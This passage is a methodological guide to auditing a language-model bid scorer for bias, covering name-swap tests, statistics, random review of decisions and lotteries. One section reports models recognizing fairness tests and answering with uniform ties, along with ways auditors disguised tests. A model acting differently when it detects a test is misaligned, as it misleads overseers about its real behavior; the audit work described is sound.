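If the agency runs its scorer at a temperature above zero, an audit run at temperature zero tests a different system from the one in use. Suppose a newcomer's name lowers a bid's chance of winning from 52% to 48%. At zero, the model might accept the bid every time under one name and reject it every time under the other. At the agency's setting, the name would change about one decision in 25. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore advise auditors to use the deployed settings. They also advise submitting the versions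 of an application in random order, so that an unannounced model update partway through doesn't affect one version more than another.

In the city's case, suppose the auditor submits 500 bids twice and 55 of them win once and lose once. Repeatability is then 89%. For those 55 bids, chance alone can decide who gets the contract, which is a problem for all bidders, not only newcomers.

### Changing something that should not matter

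A name swap also changes the text, and a model may react to almost any such change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this with 919 medical exam questions. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they switched the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence.

Yang and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study of medical advice, which had altered the patient's gender or the tone of the message. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the alteration had a larger effect than the model's random variation across reruns. In 12 of those 14, its effect was not detectably larger than that of a paraphrase, which reruns alone wouldn't have shown.

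The irrelevant edit should be about as long as the one under test, so a two-word change of company name should be compared with an irrelevant two-word change. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the text, one model changed its answer to one of the questions 6% of the time. When they paraphrased 60%, it did so 14% of the time.

This baseline can also hide a real effect. A paraphrase may shift the meaning slightly, which makes the baseline flip rate too high, and flip rates miss shifts too small to change the outcome, as noted above. Yang and colleagues saw the second problem when they asked models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female consistently moved the larger of two models toward "nurse", but it flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because few biographies were close calls.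 The city's auditor should therefore record the scores as well as the winners, since a name that lowers every bid's score by half a point is a defect even though it may change few results in one test.

If the model reads several bids at once, the order of applicants is another irrelevant detail worth testing. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to rank groups of four applicants for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender on the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference was within the margin of error, so position mattered at least about as much as any demographic cue, but not clearly more. An auditor who always listed the incumbent's version first could therefore mistake the effect of position for favoritism toward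 incumbents.

The most useful irrelevant change for the city to test is replacing a name with another from the same group. The auditor can divide the incumbents' names at random into two made-up groups, A and B, and calculate the gap in win rates between them. Vohra and Ravikiran used this kind of placebo comparison to estimate how often their design would raise a false alarm. If gaps of three or four points between A and B are common, a gap of 3.6 points between incumbents and newcomers is weak evidence that the system treats them differently.

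Even a standard commercial-style test can fail this check. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, ran nine fairness measures on a system that ranks job applicants. One of the borderline warnings was for the neutral version, which contained no demographic cue.

### Changing the firm's name

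The auditor can now test whether the company's name affects the system's decisions by submitting each of 500 bids twice, once under an incumbent's name and once under a newcomer's. The names must be real because the auditor suspects that the model's training data included the incumbents' names. The auditor uses several names from each group because any one firm's name may have associations of its own.

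| | Wins under newcomer's name | Loses under newcomer's name |
|---|---|---|
| **Wins under incumbent's name** | 70 | 40 |
| **Loses under incumbent's name** | 22 | 368 |

Of the 500 bids, 110 (22%) win under an incumbent's name and 92 (18.4%) win under a newcomer's name, a gap of 3.6 percentage points. In 438 pairs, both versions win or both lose. The gap comes entirely from the 62 discordant pairs, where only one version wins. The incumbent version wins in 40 of these and the newcomer version in 22.

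McNemar's test asks how surprising that split is. If the name had no effect, each discordant pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 31 to 31. With *b* and *c* as the two counts, the version that Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, apply to language models is:

*χ*² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (18 − 1)² ÷ 62 = 4.66

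Subtracting 1 makes the test slightly more conservative. A statistic of 4.66 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.03, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time if names had no effect.

Comparing flip rates would have missed this. The name swap changed 62 decisions and the plain rerun changed 55, a difference that could easily be chance. If the name lowered every bid's score by exactly 3.6 points, the expected flip rate would rise by only 0.13 percentage points.

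The evidence against the scorer is real but modest. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 to 6.7 points. If the name were one of three cues in the audit, the usual correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, and the result would no longer be significant. The agency also awards only 400 contracts a year, so some of the 500 bids must have competed for the same contract, and their results are not fully independent. Gao and colleagues had the same problem because they used four pairs for each job posting. They calculated the uncertainty by treating the posting, instead of the pair, as the unit.

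The auditor should work out in advance how many pairs the test needs. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, give the smallest gap that a test will detect four times out of five as 2.8 × *s* ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of pairs and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. With the city's flip rate, *s* is about 0.35, so 500 pairs can reliably detect only a gap of 4.4 points or more. The agency and the newcomers' association agreed that 20 lost contracts a year, or 2.5 points on 800 bids, would be serious. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 1,550 pairs.

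McNemar's test can also miss effects that cancel out. If newcomers' names helped in software contracts and hurt in construction, the test could show no overall effect. The auditor can test each type of contract separately, but this requires more pairs.

### What name swaps have found in language models

Gao and colleagues ran the largest hiring test of this kind. They gave 14 models job postings and candidate profiles and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. It gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, choosing the one with the White name in 953 and the one with the Black name in 443. Gao and colleagues describe this gap as larger than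 the one among human employers, citing a figure of 1.6 points from Kline and colleagues. However, the main result Kline and colleagues report is 2.1 points, which is almost the same as the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo.

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correction for the number of models. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve later models with gender results favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

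Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models to behave may explain the reversal. That is plausible, but the "before" group is a single model. They also accounted for pairs that share a posting but not for pairs that share a name, and adding more postings doesn't average out the quirks of the names chosen.

Vohra and Ravikiran found much less disparity when they tested whether the results of an earlier benchmark on charitable aid held elsewhere. In that benchmark, models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests, mostly about jobs, loans and urgent medical care, to five recent models. They planned 36 comparisons across four groups, three fields and three kinds of question (a rating, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking). None was significant after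 correction for the number of tests. Black job applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the gap in the aid study.

The two studies disagree even about yes-or-no hiring decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated a racial gap of 0.2 percentage points, pooled over their models, with a confidence interval within half a point of zero. Gao and colleagues found gaps of about a point or more in several recent models, including Qwen3.5-397B, which both studies tested. A possible reason is that Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic résumés, so they may have had few borderline cases where a name could change the decision, while Gao and colleagues used about 6,000 job postings.

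Other recent results are mixed. Young and Matthews tested 17 models on decisions about pain treatment, and none of their 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. The choice of model mattered far more. The same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers from one model setup and 93% from another. However, the first part of their study could not rule out differences as large as about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations.

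Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, most of them fairly old, to estimate a salary. Each model answered in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

The male and female résumés also differed in wording, with phrases such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. A test on 300 résumés separated the two influences by combining each name with each style of wording. Male-style wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Without this test, an auditor could have attributed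 the whole gap to the name.

In these studies, the direction of the gap depends on the model and the question, so they don't support a general conclusion that language models are biased or unbiased in hiring. None of them tested a city's bid scorer.

### Checking that the audit could have found something

A result of "no difference" means little unless the audit could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their audit by adding disparities of known size to the medical rankings and checking whether their analysis recovered them.

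| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted values, but only the two larger disparities are distinguishable from zero. The ranking penalty in the aid study was just 0.067 places, so the planted disparities don't show that the audit could have detected an effect of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected 3,000 more hiring rankings of four applicants each, which let them rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 places. For lending and medical care, they could not rule out a penalty the size of the published one.

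The city's auditor can do something similar with the 500 unchanged bids from the first stage. In each pair, the auditor labels one copy "newcomer" at random, then changes 20 of the newcomer copies' wins to losses, which creates a gap of about four percentage points. McNemar's test would detect this gap in roughly seven out of ten repetitions. If the audit then found no significant gap between real names, the report could state how large a gap the audit would probably have detected.

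Changing the results in this way checks the statistics, but not whether the model detected the cue. To test that, Yang and colleagues switched a patient's gender in the text and asked the model whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for a small model and 96% for a larger one. The auditor could similarly ask the scorer, in a separate session, which firms have worked for the city before. If it can't distinguish the incumbents' names from the newcomers', an even split shows only that these names carried no signal.

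### Models that recognize the test

A model may also detect that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. When the request contained one résumé under four names of different races, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" every time when given a list of options, and described it as such a test 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

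The models ranked all four applicants equal every time they compared these identical résumés. They did the same when the résumés differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties are not necessarily a sign of careful fairness. The researchers had allowed ties, and a tie is the natural answer to four copies of the same text. The side-by-side test therefore shows nothing about how a model would treat applicants who really differ.

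To get around this, Vohra and Ravikiran hid the names among résumés of varying quality and rotated them so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level. Models describing the request in their own words then called it a fairness test only 2% of the time. When they chose from a list, they picked that answer for 70% of the disguised tests. They also picked it for 74% of similar requests with no demographic contrast, so the list itself had evidently suggested the answer.

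The city can avoid much of the problem by using real bids from its archive and submitting the two versions of each bid in separate sessions. Disguising the test this way creates a risk that the auditor will lose track of which bids went with which names. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but their names had ended up on weaker résumés. On matched résumés, the difference shrank to 0.01. The city's test avoids this mistake as long as every bid appears under both kinds of name and the auditor discards any incomplete pair.

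### One cue or several

An audit can signal a person's group in ways other than a name, and the choice of signal can change the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four signals: the user's first name, dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male". They gave three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal and salary advice, where the right answer didn't depend on race or gender.

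In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue suggested that the model favored Black users while another suggested the opposite, and the difference was too large to be chance. Gender cues conflicted in the same way in eight of the nine combinations. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Results based on names differed from the majority least often. But the majority isn't necessarily right, and giving advice is a different task from choosing among applicants.

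One reason for the conflict is that models often fail to detect some cues. When told explicitly that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 identified the user's race correctly 99.3% of the time. From a first name alone, it did so 8.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on the list of names. A null result from a name swap may therefore mean that the model treats the groups alike or that it did not infer the group from the name.

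Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each separately. A city bid can show that a firm is a newcomer through its name, a recent registration date or a list of references from other cities. The name should be irrelevant if the agency has put names on its list of cues. The references may be legitimate evidence of merit, so the auditor can't treat them the same way as the name.

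### What the test misses

A system can pass a name-swap test and still disadvantage newcomers through proxies, which are details that correlate with group membership. Suppose the scorer gives extra points to bids that mention the city's internal project codes, which incumbents know and newcomers don't. Swapping the name leaves the codes in place, so both versions receive the same decision. A proxy can affect decisions even if the model never identifies the group. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, OLMo-2 never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. An auditor who suspects that the project codes are a proxy can test this by adding them to some bids and removing them from others, but can't test for proxies that no one has thought of.

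The test also leaves out the people who work with the model. Clerks may reject bids before scoring, and an official may trust a favorable summary more readily when the firm is familiar. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that their results describe a model without the checks a hospital would add. Realistic context can also increase bias. Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts contained realistic hiring details, and gaps of up to 12 points appeared in favor of Black and female candidates. To test the officials too, the auditor would have to send paired bids through the whole process, for example to duplicate committees that don't know about each other.

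A model may treat a name differently when it compares five bids together than when it rates each one alone, as the aid study reported, and some effects appear only in comparison. The auditor should therefore test whichever format the agency uses. A gap of 3.6 percentage points on 800 newcomer bids suggests 29 lost contracts a year, but newcomers as a group would probably gain fewer than that if the agency hid every name at once. The experiment changes one bid at a time while its rivals stay the same, and some of the contracts that a renamed newcomer would win currently go to other newcomers.

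### Whether a group can be a single detail

Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises a deeper objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). A paired test assumes that a researcher can change a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same. She argues that race can't be separated in this way because it consists of social relations and meanings that also shape where people live, which schools they attend and how others read their achievements. Removing all of that to isolate race would leave little more than a skin color or a name. In her view, deciding which differences count as discrimination requires an account of what race means in a society and what people owe one another, which no experiment can supply.

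This problem arises with the city's two groups, newcomers and incumbents. A newcomer is defined as a firm that has never worked for the city. If the auditor puts an incumbent's name on a newcomer's bid, the bid describes a firm with a familiar name and no local record, and no such firm may exist. If the auditor also adds the incumbent's record, the bid changes in a way that the criteria may reward.

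One reply is to make a narrower claim, as Bertrand and Mullainathan do when they note that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds. An employer who calls back Emily but not Lakisha has still treated two equally qualified applicants differently, whatever race ultimately is. Another reply, which the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow give in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), is to accept that race is a composite and study its separable parts, such as names, dialect or neighborhood, one at a time.

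Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from statistics. Every edit to a prompt changes the wording along with the attribute, so "the effect of gender" has no single value. They list three remedies: define the change more narrowly, show that the result holds across many versions of it, or estimate the average effect across versions and compare it with the effect of harmless edits. The second remedy looks difficult because Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group often gave opposite results.

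These replies are a stronger defense of a finding of unequal treatment than of a finding of equal treatment. If the agency has declared names irrelevant and a larger test confirms the 3.6-point gap, the scorer is breaking the agency's own rule, and showing this doesn't require a theory of what a newcomer is. If the test instead found an even split, Kohler-Hausmann's objection would still apply. The association could reply that its members lose because the criteria reward a history that the city itself granted, and changing the name on a bid doesn't test that complaint.

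## Random samples, lotteries and random assignment

An auditor has to think of a test, such as swapping a company's name or deleting a project code, before running it. A random sample of decisions can also reveal errors that nobody suspected. People often confuse this kind of random review with two other uses of chance in audits, partial lotteries and random assignment. In random review, the auditor draws past decisions by lot and examines them closely, which shows how often the system breaks its own rules. In a partial lottery, the agency draws the winner by lot from applicants whose scores are too close to separate, so some applicants win whom the system would have narrowly rejected. In random assignment, chance decides whether a model, a human panel or both handle a case, which shows what difference the model makes.

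### Rereading a random sample of losing bids

The city's auditor numbers the 1,600 losing bids, draws 100 at random, and mixes in some winning bids so that the evaluators can't assume every bid lost. Two experienced evaluators score each bid using the published criteria, without seeing the model's score. They then read the model's score and its written reasons and look for serious scoring errors, which the audit plan defines beforehand: the model overlooked something in the bid, invented a fact, added up the points wrongly, or applied a criterion that the agency never published.

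Suppose they find a serious error in 9 of the 100 bids. The estimated error rate is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 16%. Across all 1,600 losing bids, that means roughly 144 with a serious error, and plausibly from 80 to 260.

Reviewers can check whether the model read a bid correctly without knowing which bid deserved to win. If the model marked a bid down for having no safety plan, and the plan is on page 14, the model was wrong, regardless of how much a safety plan should count. But the reviewers can't determine from the same review whether the city should give experience 10 points or 30. If a reviewer would have given a management plan seven points and the model gave it six, the auditor should record a disagreement, not an error.

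Most errors don't change who wins. If correcting all nine scores would have made three of the bids win, the estimated rate of wrongly lost contracts would be 3%, with an interval of about 1% to 8.5%. This figure leaves out any bids that lost because the model gave the winner points it didn't earn, so the auditor also needs a sample of winning bids.

The audit mainly requires skilled labor. If two evaluators each spend four hours per bid, 100 bids take 800 hours, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many hours. Even if the evaluators found no errors in 100 bids, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 48 bids overall.

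Comparing groups takes a larger sample. Newcomers submitted 680 of the losing bids and incumbents 920, so a random 100 would include about 42 from newcomers. Suppose six of those 42 contained errors (14%), against three of the 58 from incumbents (5%). Even if both groups had the same underlying error rate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. To detect such a difference reliably, the auditor would need about 160 bids from each group. If a group submitted only 40 losing bids, the auditor should read all of them.

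The agency must also decide in advance what to do for firms whose bids contain errors. If it corrects only the nine in the sample, roughly 135 other firms with the same grievance get no correction. A fairer policy is to use the nine errors to find the fault, then check all 1,600 bids for it. Bidders have little reason to object to the review, since the evaluators work from documents the agency already holds. The sample also includes firms that would never have complained, which later helps the auditor interpret the number of disputes.

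### What random audits of public spending found

Governments have used random audits for decades to look for corruption, and the best evidence comes from Brazil. In 2003 its federal comptroller began drawing municipalities by lot and auditing how they had spent federal money. Officials hold the draw in public alongside the national lottery and have invited journalists and political parties to watch. The comptroller then sends 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two to inspect a random selection of projects. The auditors can't add projects on their own initiative. By February 2015 the program had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

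Because the draw was random, municipalities audited for the second time should otherwise resemble those audited for the first time. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) used this in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* to estimate how an audit affects later behavior. Corruption was about 8% lower in municipalities that had already been audited. It also fell by 7.5% when a neighboring municipality was audited, provided there were local media to report it. Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to fear of legal consequences, and they found no reduction in ordinary mismanagement.

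In an experiment that Avis and colleagues summarize, the Brazilian comptroller also tested the effect of threatening an audit. It told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, in a year's time. The share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

Publishing the results matters too. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt mayors whose audits came out afterwards. Publication before the vote lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points where auditors had reported two corrupt practices, and raised it by 17 points where they had found none and the town had a local radio station.

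*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment on road building in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, randomly chosen villages learned that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what the roads had really cost. They couldn't account for 27.7% of reported spending in the ordinary villages and 19.2% in those expecting an audit. An audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

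The official auditors reported violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, and almost none would have supported a prosecution. Olken could distinguish missing paperwork from missing gravel because he had the engineers' estimates. An auditor of bid scoring has no independent measure of merit, so a high count of violations could mean serious unfairness or careless filing. The city's plan should therefore define a serious error narrowly.

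These experiments also suggest that the city should expect less deterrence than Brazil or Indonesia got. The prospect of an audit may lead a mayor who fears prosecution to steal less, but it doesn't make a language model overlook fewer safety plans. The model's errors are closer to mismanagement than to theft, and the Brazilian audits did not reduce mismanagement. Random review may still make officials check the model's work more carefully before they sign it.

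### How an audit can push officials away from open competition

Audits can also make purchasing worse. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, studied Chile, where public bodies can buy through an open auction or, in certain circumstances, contract directly with a supplier of their choice. The government was promoting auctions, but the comptroller's standard checklist had 53 checks for auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts, so an official who ran an auction had many more chances to be caught in a mistake.

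The comptroller chose whom to audit using a secret score with cutoffs, not at random. Gerardino and colleagues compared bodies just above a cutoff with otherwise similar bodies just below it. Those just above were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to face an audit. The share of their spending that went through auctions was about 7 to 9 percentage points lower, and direct contracts made up most of the difference. Officials justified more than half of the extra direct contracts as emergencies, the easiest excuse to abuse. Incumbent suppliers also won more of the contracts from bodies just above the cutoff.

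The city could easily repeat this mistake. If the auditor reviews only contracts that the model scored, an official can avoid scrutiny by declaring an emergency and hiring a familiar firm. An audit prompted by newcomers' complaints would then leave newcomers with fewer contracts to bid for. The auditor should draw its sample from all the city's contracts, including those awarded without competition.

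Gerardino and colleagues also suggest that auditors check a random subset of the steps in an auction, which is the longer procedure, so that auctions and direct contracts face the same number of checks. They also suggest examining the stated reason for avoiding an auction more closely, auditing bodies more often if they make heavy use of direct contracts, or reducing the penalties for minor slips in auctions.

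Officials react to more than formal penalties, which are fairly rare in Chile. In a survey of Chilean procurement officers, 73% rated the overall consequences of an audit finding as at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year. They worried about their careers and how they would look to others. An agency that wants its staff to report the model's errors should therefore avoid treating every error as a personal failure.

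### Drawing lots when scores are too close

Random review doesn't change any decisions, so it can't show how a losing bidder would have performed. A partial lottery can show this for a few losing bidders. Research funders have tried partial lotteries the most, because they often have to choose between proposals with almost identical scores. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) quotes two critics who call the usual system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". It also cites a study which found that reliably detecting small differences between average scores could take 100 or more reviewers per proposal.

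Someone has to decide which applicants are too close to separate, and Heyard and colleagues describe a method for this. A statistical model treats each score as the sum of the proposal's quality, the reviewer's strictness and noise. It then calculates each proposal's expected rank:

expected rank of *i* = 1 + Σ P(*k* is at least as good as *i*), summed over every rival *k*

One of the city's contracts might receive five bids. If the probabilities that the four rivals are at least as good as bid A are 45%, 10%, 5% and 0%, bid A's expected rank is 1.6. Bid B, the closest rival, might have an expected rank of 1.85. The funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal the budget can cover. Only one bid can win this contract, so the line is bid A's expected rank, 1.6. Any bid whose range of likely ranks includes 1.6 enters the draw.

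The width of that range determines how many enter the draw. The Swiss funder uses a 50% interval, which Heyard and colleagues call "a political choice" made to keep the groups small. A 95% interval would send many more proposals to the draw. The agency should fix the width before it sees any scores, so that an official can't widen it until a favored firm qualifies.

Using one model to score all its bids creates another problem for the city. Scoring each bid ten times would show how much the model's scores vary at random, but all ten scores would share any systematic mistake. The range calculated from them would then be too narrow. Scores from several human reviewers, or from different models, would give a more realistic range.

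*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) raises two objections to the Swiss approach. First, it proves that a funder who fully trusts a statistical model of its reviews can always find a fixed selection that maximizes expected value, so by that standard the funder gains nothing from a draw. Second, it shows that the Swiss rule can violate two sensible requirements: that a bigger budget should never hurt a proposal's chances, and that small changes in the reviews should have only small effects.

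The second objection is a reason to find a better rule. The first is correct, but it assumes that the funder's model is right, which is what an auditor wants to find out. The case for a draw therefore rests on what the agency can learn from it and on its protection against possible bias in the scores.

### Three funders' experience

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) tried lotteries in a fellowship scheme for young researchers from 2018 to 2020, then allowed them in all its schemes from 2021. The president of its research council expected lotteries to affect "only very few applications", according to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. Panel members later worried that scores were bunching at the top of the nine-point scale and sending too many proposals into the draw. Consultants examined 3,137 proposals and found these fears largely unfounded, according to CultureBase's *Evaluation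 of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024). Research council members remained more skeptical of SNSF's new evaluation procedure than applicants did.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, gives chance a much larger role. Since 2022, its experts have checked only whether applications for small grants, worth up to £10,000, meet a quality threshold. About 60% pass, and a random draw selects the winners from these. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards, a success rate of 19%. If the usual share passed, about one in three applications in the draw won.

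The British Academy reports more diverse winners in *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The last row below comes from interim figures that the Academy gave to Times Higher Education, which published them in *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

| Group | Share of applications before | Share of awards before | Share of applications after | Share of awards after |
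|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 11% | 19% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| All non-white applicants | 25% | 19% | 35% | 34% |

For Asian applicants, the share of awards rose by as much as the share of applications, so the gap between them stayed at two points. This suggests that the lottery helped mainly by attracting different applicants. For all non-white applicants, the gap shrank from six points to one, which suggests that selection became more even. Simple before-and-after comparisons like these can't settle which explanation is right. The draw ignores ethnicity, so any gap that persists over many rounds must arise when the experts apply the threshold, and an auditor can look there next.

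The change in applicants is better established. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the scheme's applicants with applicants for two Academy fellowships and estimated that the lottery brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and it doesn't yet know enough about the research they produced.

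The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, built a comparison group into the lottery for its "Experiment!" program, which offered up to €120,000 for risky ideas. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes the process used from 2017. In each round, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications. A jury then removed those it considered unfit for funding and picked the 15 to 20 it thought best. Finally, the foundation put every fundable application into a drum, including the jury's favorites, and drew as many as the jury had picked.

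The foundation could therefore compare projects the jury preferred with a random selection of fundable ones. In both groups, 60% of projects led to publications, and the numbers of patent applications were similar. Women's share of grants rose from one in six to one in four, matching their share of applications.

This is some of the most direct evidence on whether a jury's final ranking predicts success, but the sample is small. The program funded only 183 projects, including those from before the lottery. Even with 80 projects in each group, if both groups had a publication rate of 60%, the true difference could plausibly be about 15 points in either direction. The result also doesn't show what would happen without expert review, because experts had already removed the weakest applications before the draw.

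### How applicants react to a draw

The city's bidders can already lose a contract through bad luck, because the model sometimes reverses its decision when the same bid comes in again. The obvious objection to a partial lottery is that it also makes someone lose a contract or a grant by chance. But a lottery makes the chance visible and gives near-equal bidders the same odds, whereas the model's randomness may favor one of them.

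Applicants seem to accept draws fairly well, though most of the evidence comes from the funders. The Volkswagen Foundation said it received no complaints from applicants and that all its jurors came to favor the process, according to *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) by DORA, a campaign to reform research assessment. In the foundation's survey, which covered only grant winners, 92% of respondents said the procedure promoted equal opportunities. Rejected applicants to the British Academy reportedly liked being able to tell their universities that they had passed the quality test and lost only in the draw, but Times Higher Education describes this evidence as anecdotal.

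A German funding scheme drew lots first and reviewed only the applications drawn. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) found that submissions from women rose by 10% and funded projects from women by 23% compared with the earlier procedure. The new approach cost an estimated 68% less than conventional review, and around half of the applicants preferred it. The city shouldn't copy this for contracts, because an initial draw could eliminate the only competent bid for a bridge repair.

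A draw limited to marginal cases, where applicants only just succeed or only just fail, carries less risk. Suppose the top two bids are too close to separate in 60 of the city's 400 contracts. If the agency draws lots between the two bids for each one, about 30 contracts will go to the bid that the model ranked second. If those contracts turn out as well as the rest of the 60, the model's ordering of close bids is probably worthless.

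One year of draws would provide little evidence. If 80% of the contracts in each group went well, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates would extend about 20 percentage points either way. After five years, with 150 contracts in each group, it would still extend about nine. The results also wouldn't cover bids that the model ranked fourth or fifth, because those never enter the draw. Even so, the choice between the two bids in a draw doesn't depend on how the model ranked them, which makes later comparisons between newcomers and incumbents more trustworthy.

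### The cost of buying missing outcomes

An auditor who wants to know about bids further down the ranking could ask the agency to accept some that it would normally reject. Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, work out how to do this cheaply. Their example is a bank that learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The auditor can override some of the rejections, and the bill has two parts:

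audit cost = (applicants examined × cost of examining one) + (applicants who fail × cost of a failure)

In the city's case, suppose examining a rejected bid costs $300 and fixing a failed contract costs $50,000. If the agency accepted 200 such bids and 30% of the contracts failed, the examinations would cost $60,000 and the failures $3 million. Costs rise quickly with greater precision, because detecting a gap half as large generally takes about four times as many outcomes.

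Small groups raise the cost further if the auditor ignores group membership when sampling. If a group makes up 5% of the rejected applicants and the auditor needs 100 outcomes from it, accepting rejected applicants as they come would mean accepting about 2,000 people. Das and colleagues sample each group separately, so the auditor stops paying for outcomes from a group once it has enough. They prove that, without assumptions about the applicants, no method can do substantially better. On standard datasets, their methods cut the cost by about half compared with simpler approaches.

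They can reduce the cost further by assuming that the features of good and bad applicants in each group follow a known type of statistical distribution. The number of expensive failures then no longer grows with the precision required. An auditor can't easily check that assumption for something as varied as construction bids.

A bank can also make an extra loan without refusing anyone else, but a city that gives a street-resurfacing contract to a rejected bidder takes the work away from the firm that would have won. Drawing lots between near-equal bids is much easier to defend, because the city has no good reason to expect the lower-ranked firm to do worse.

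### Assigning contracts to a panel with or without the model

To find out whether the city's decisions are better or fairer with the model than without it, the agency can randomly choose which contracts the model helps with. The methods above do not show this.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release people after an arrest and on what conditions. A risk score estimates from a person's age and criminal record how likely they are to miss court or commit a new crime. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the score. Seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It seemed to increase a bias against men but had little effect on racial differences.

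The trial measured the effect of showing the score to a judge, which can differ greatly from the effect of following it. Even a fair score can do harm if the judge follows it only for some defendants, and a biased score that the judge ignores does none.

The city could randomly assign 200 contracts to a panel that works alone and 200 to a panel that sees the model's scores. It should assign whole contracts, so that all five bidders for a job face the same procedure. Each bidder then has the same chance of facing either procedure, which addresses much of the concern that experiments are unfair to participants. The agency should still announce the trial before firms bid.

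The simplest result to compare is the number of contracts newcomers win under each procedure, which requires no judgment of merit. Suppose they would win 70 of 200 contracts when the panel works alone and 60 of 200 when it sees the scores. Over the year's 400 contracts, that difference amounts to 20, which the agency and the newcomers' association agreed would be serious. But with only 200 contracts in each group, the comparison would detect a difference of that size only about one time in five.

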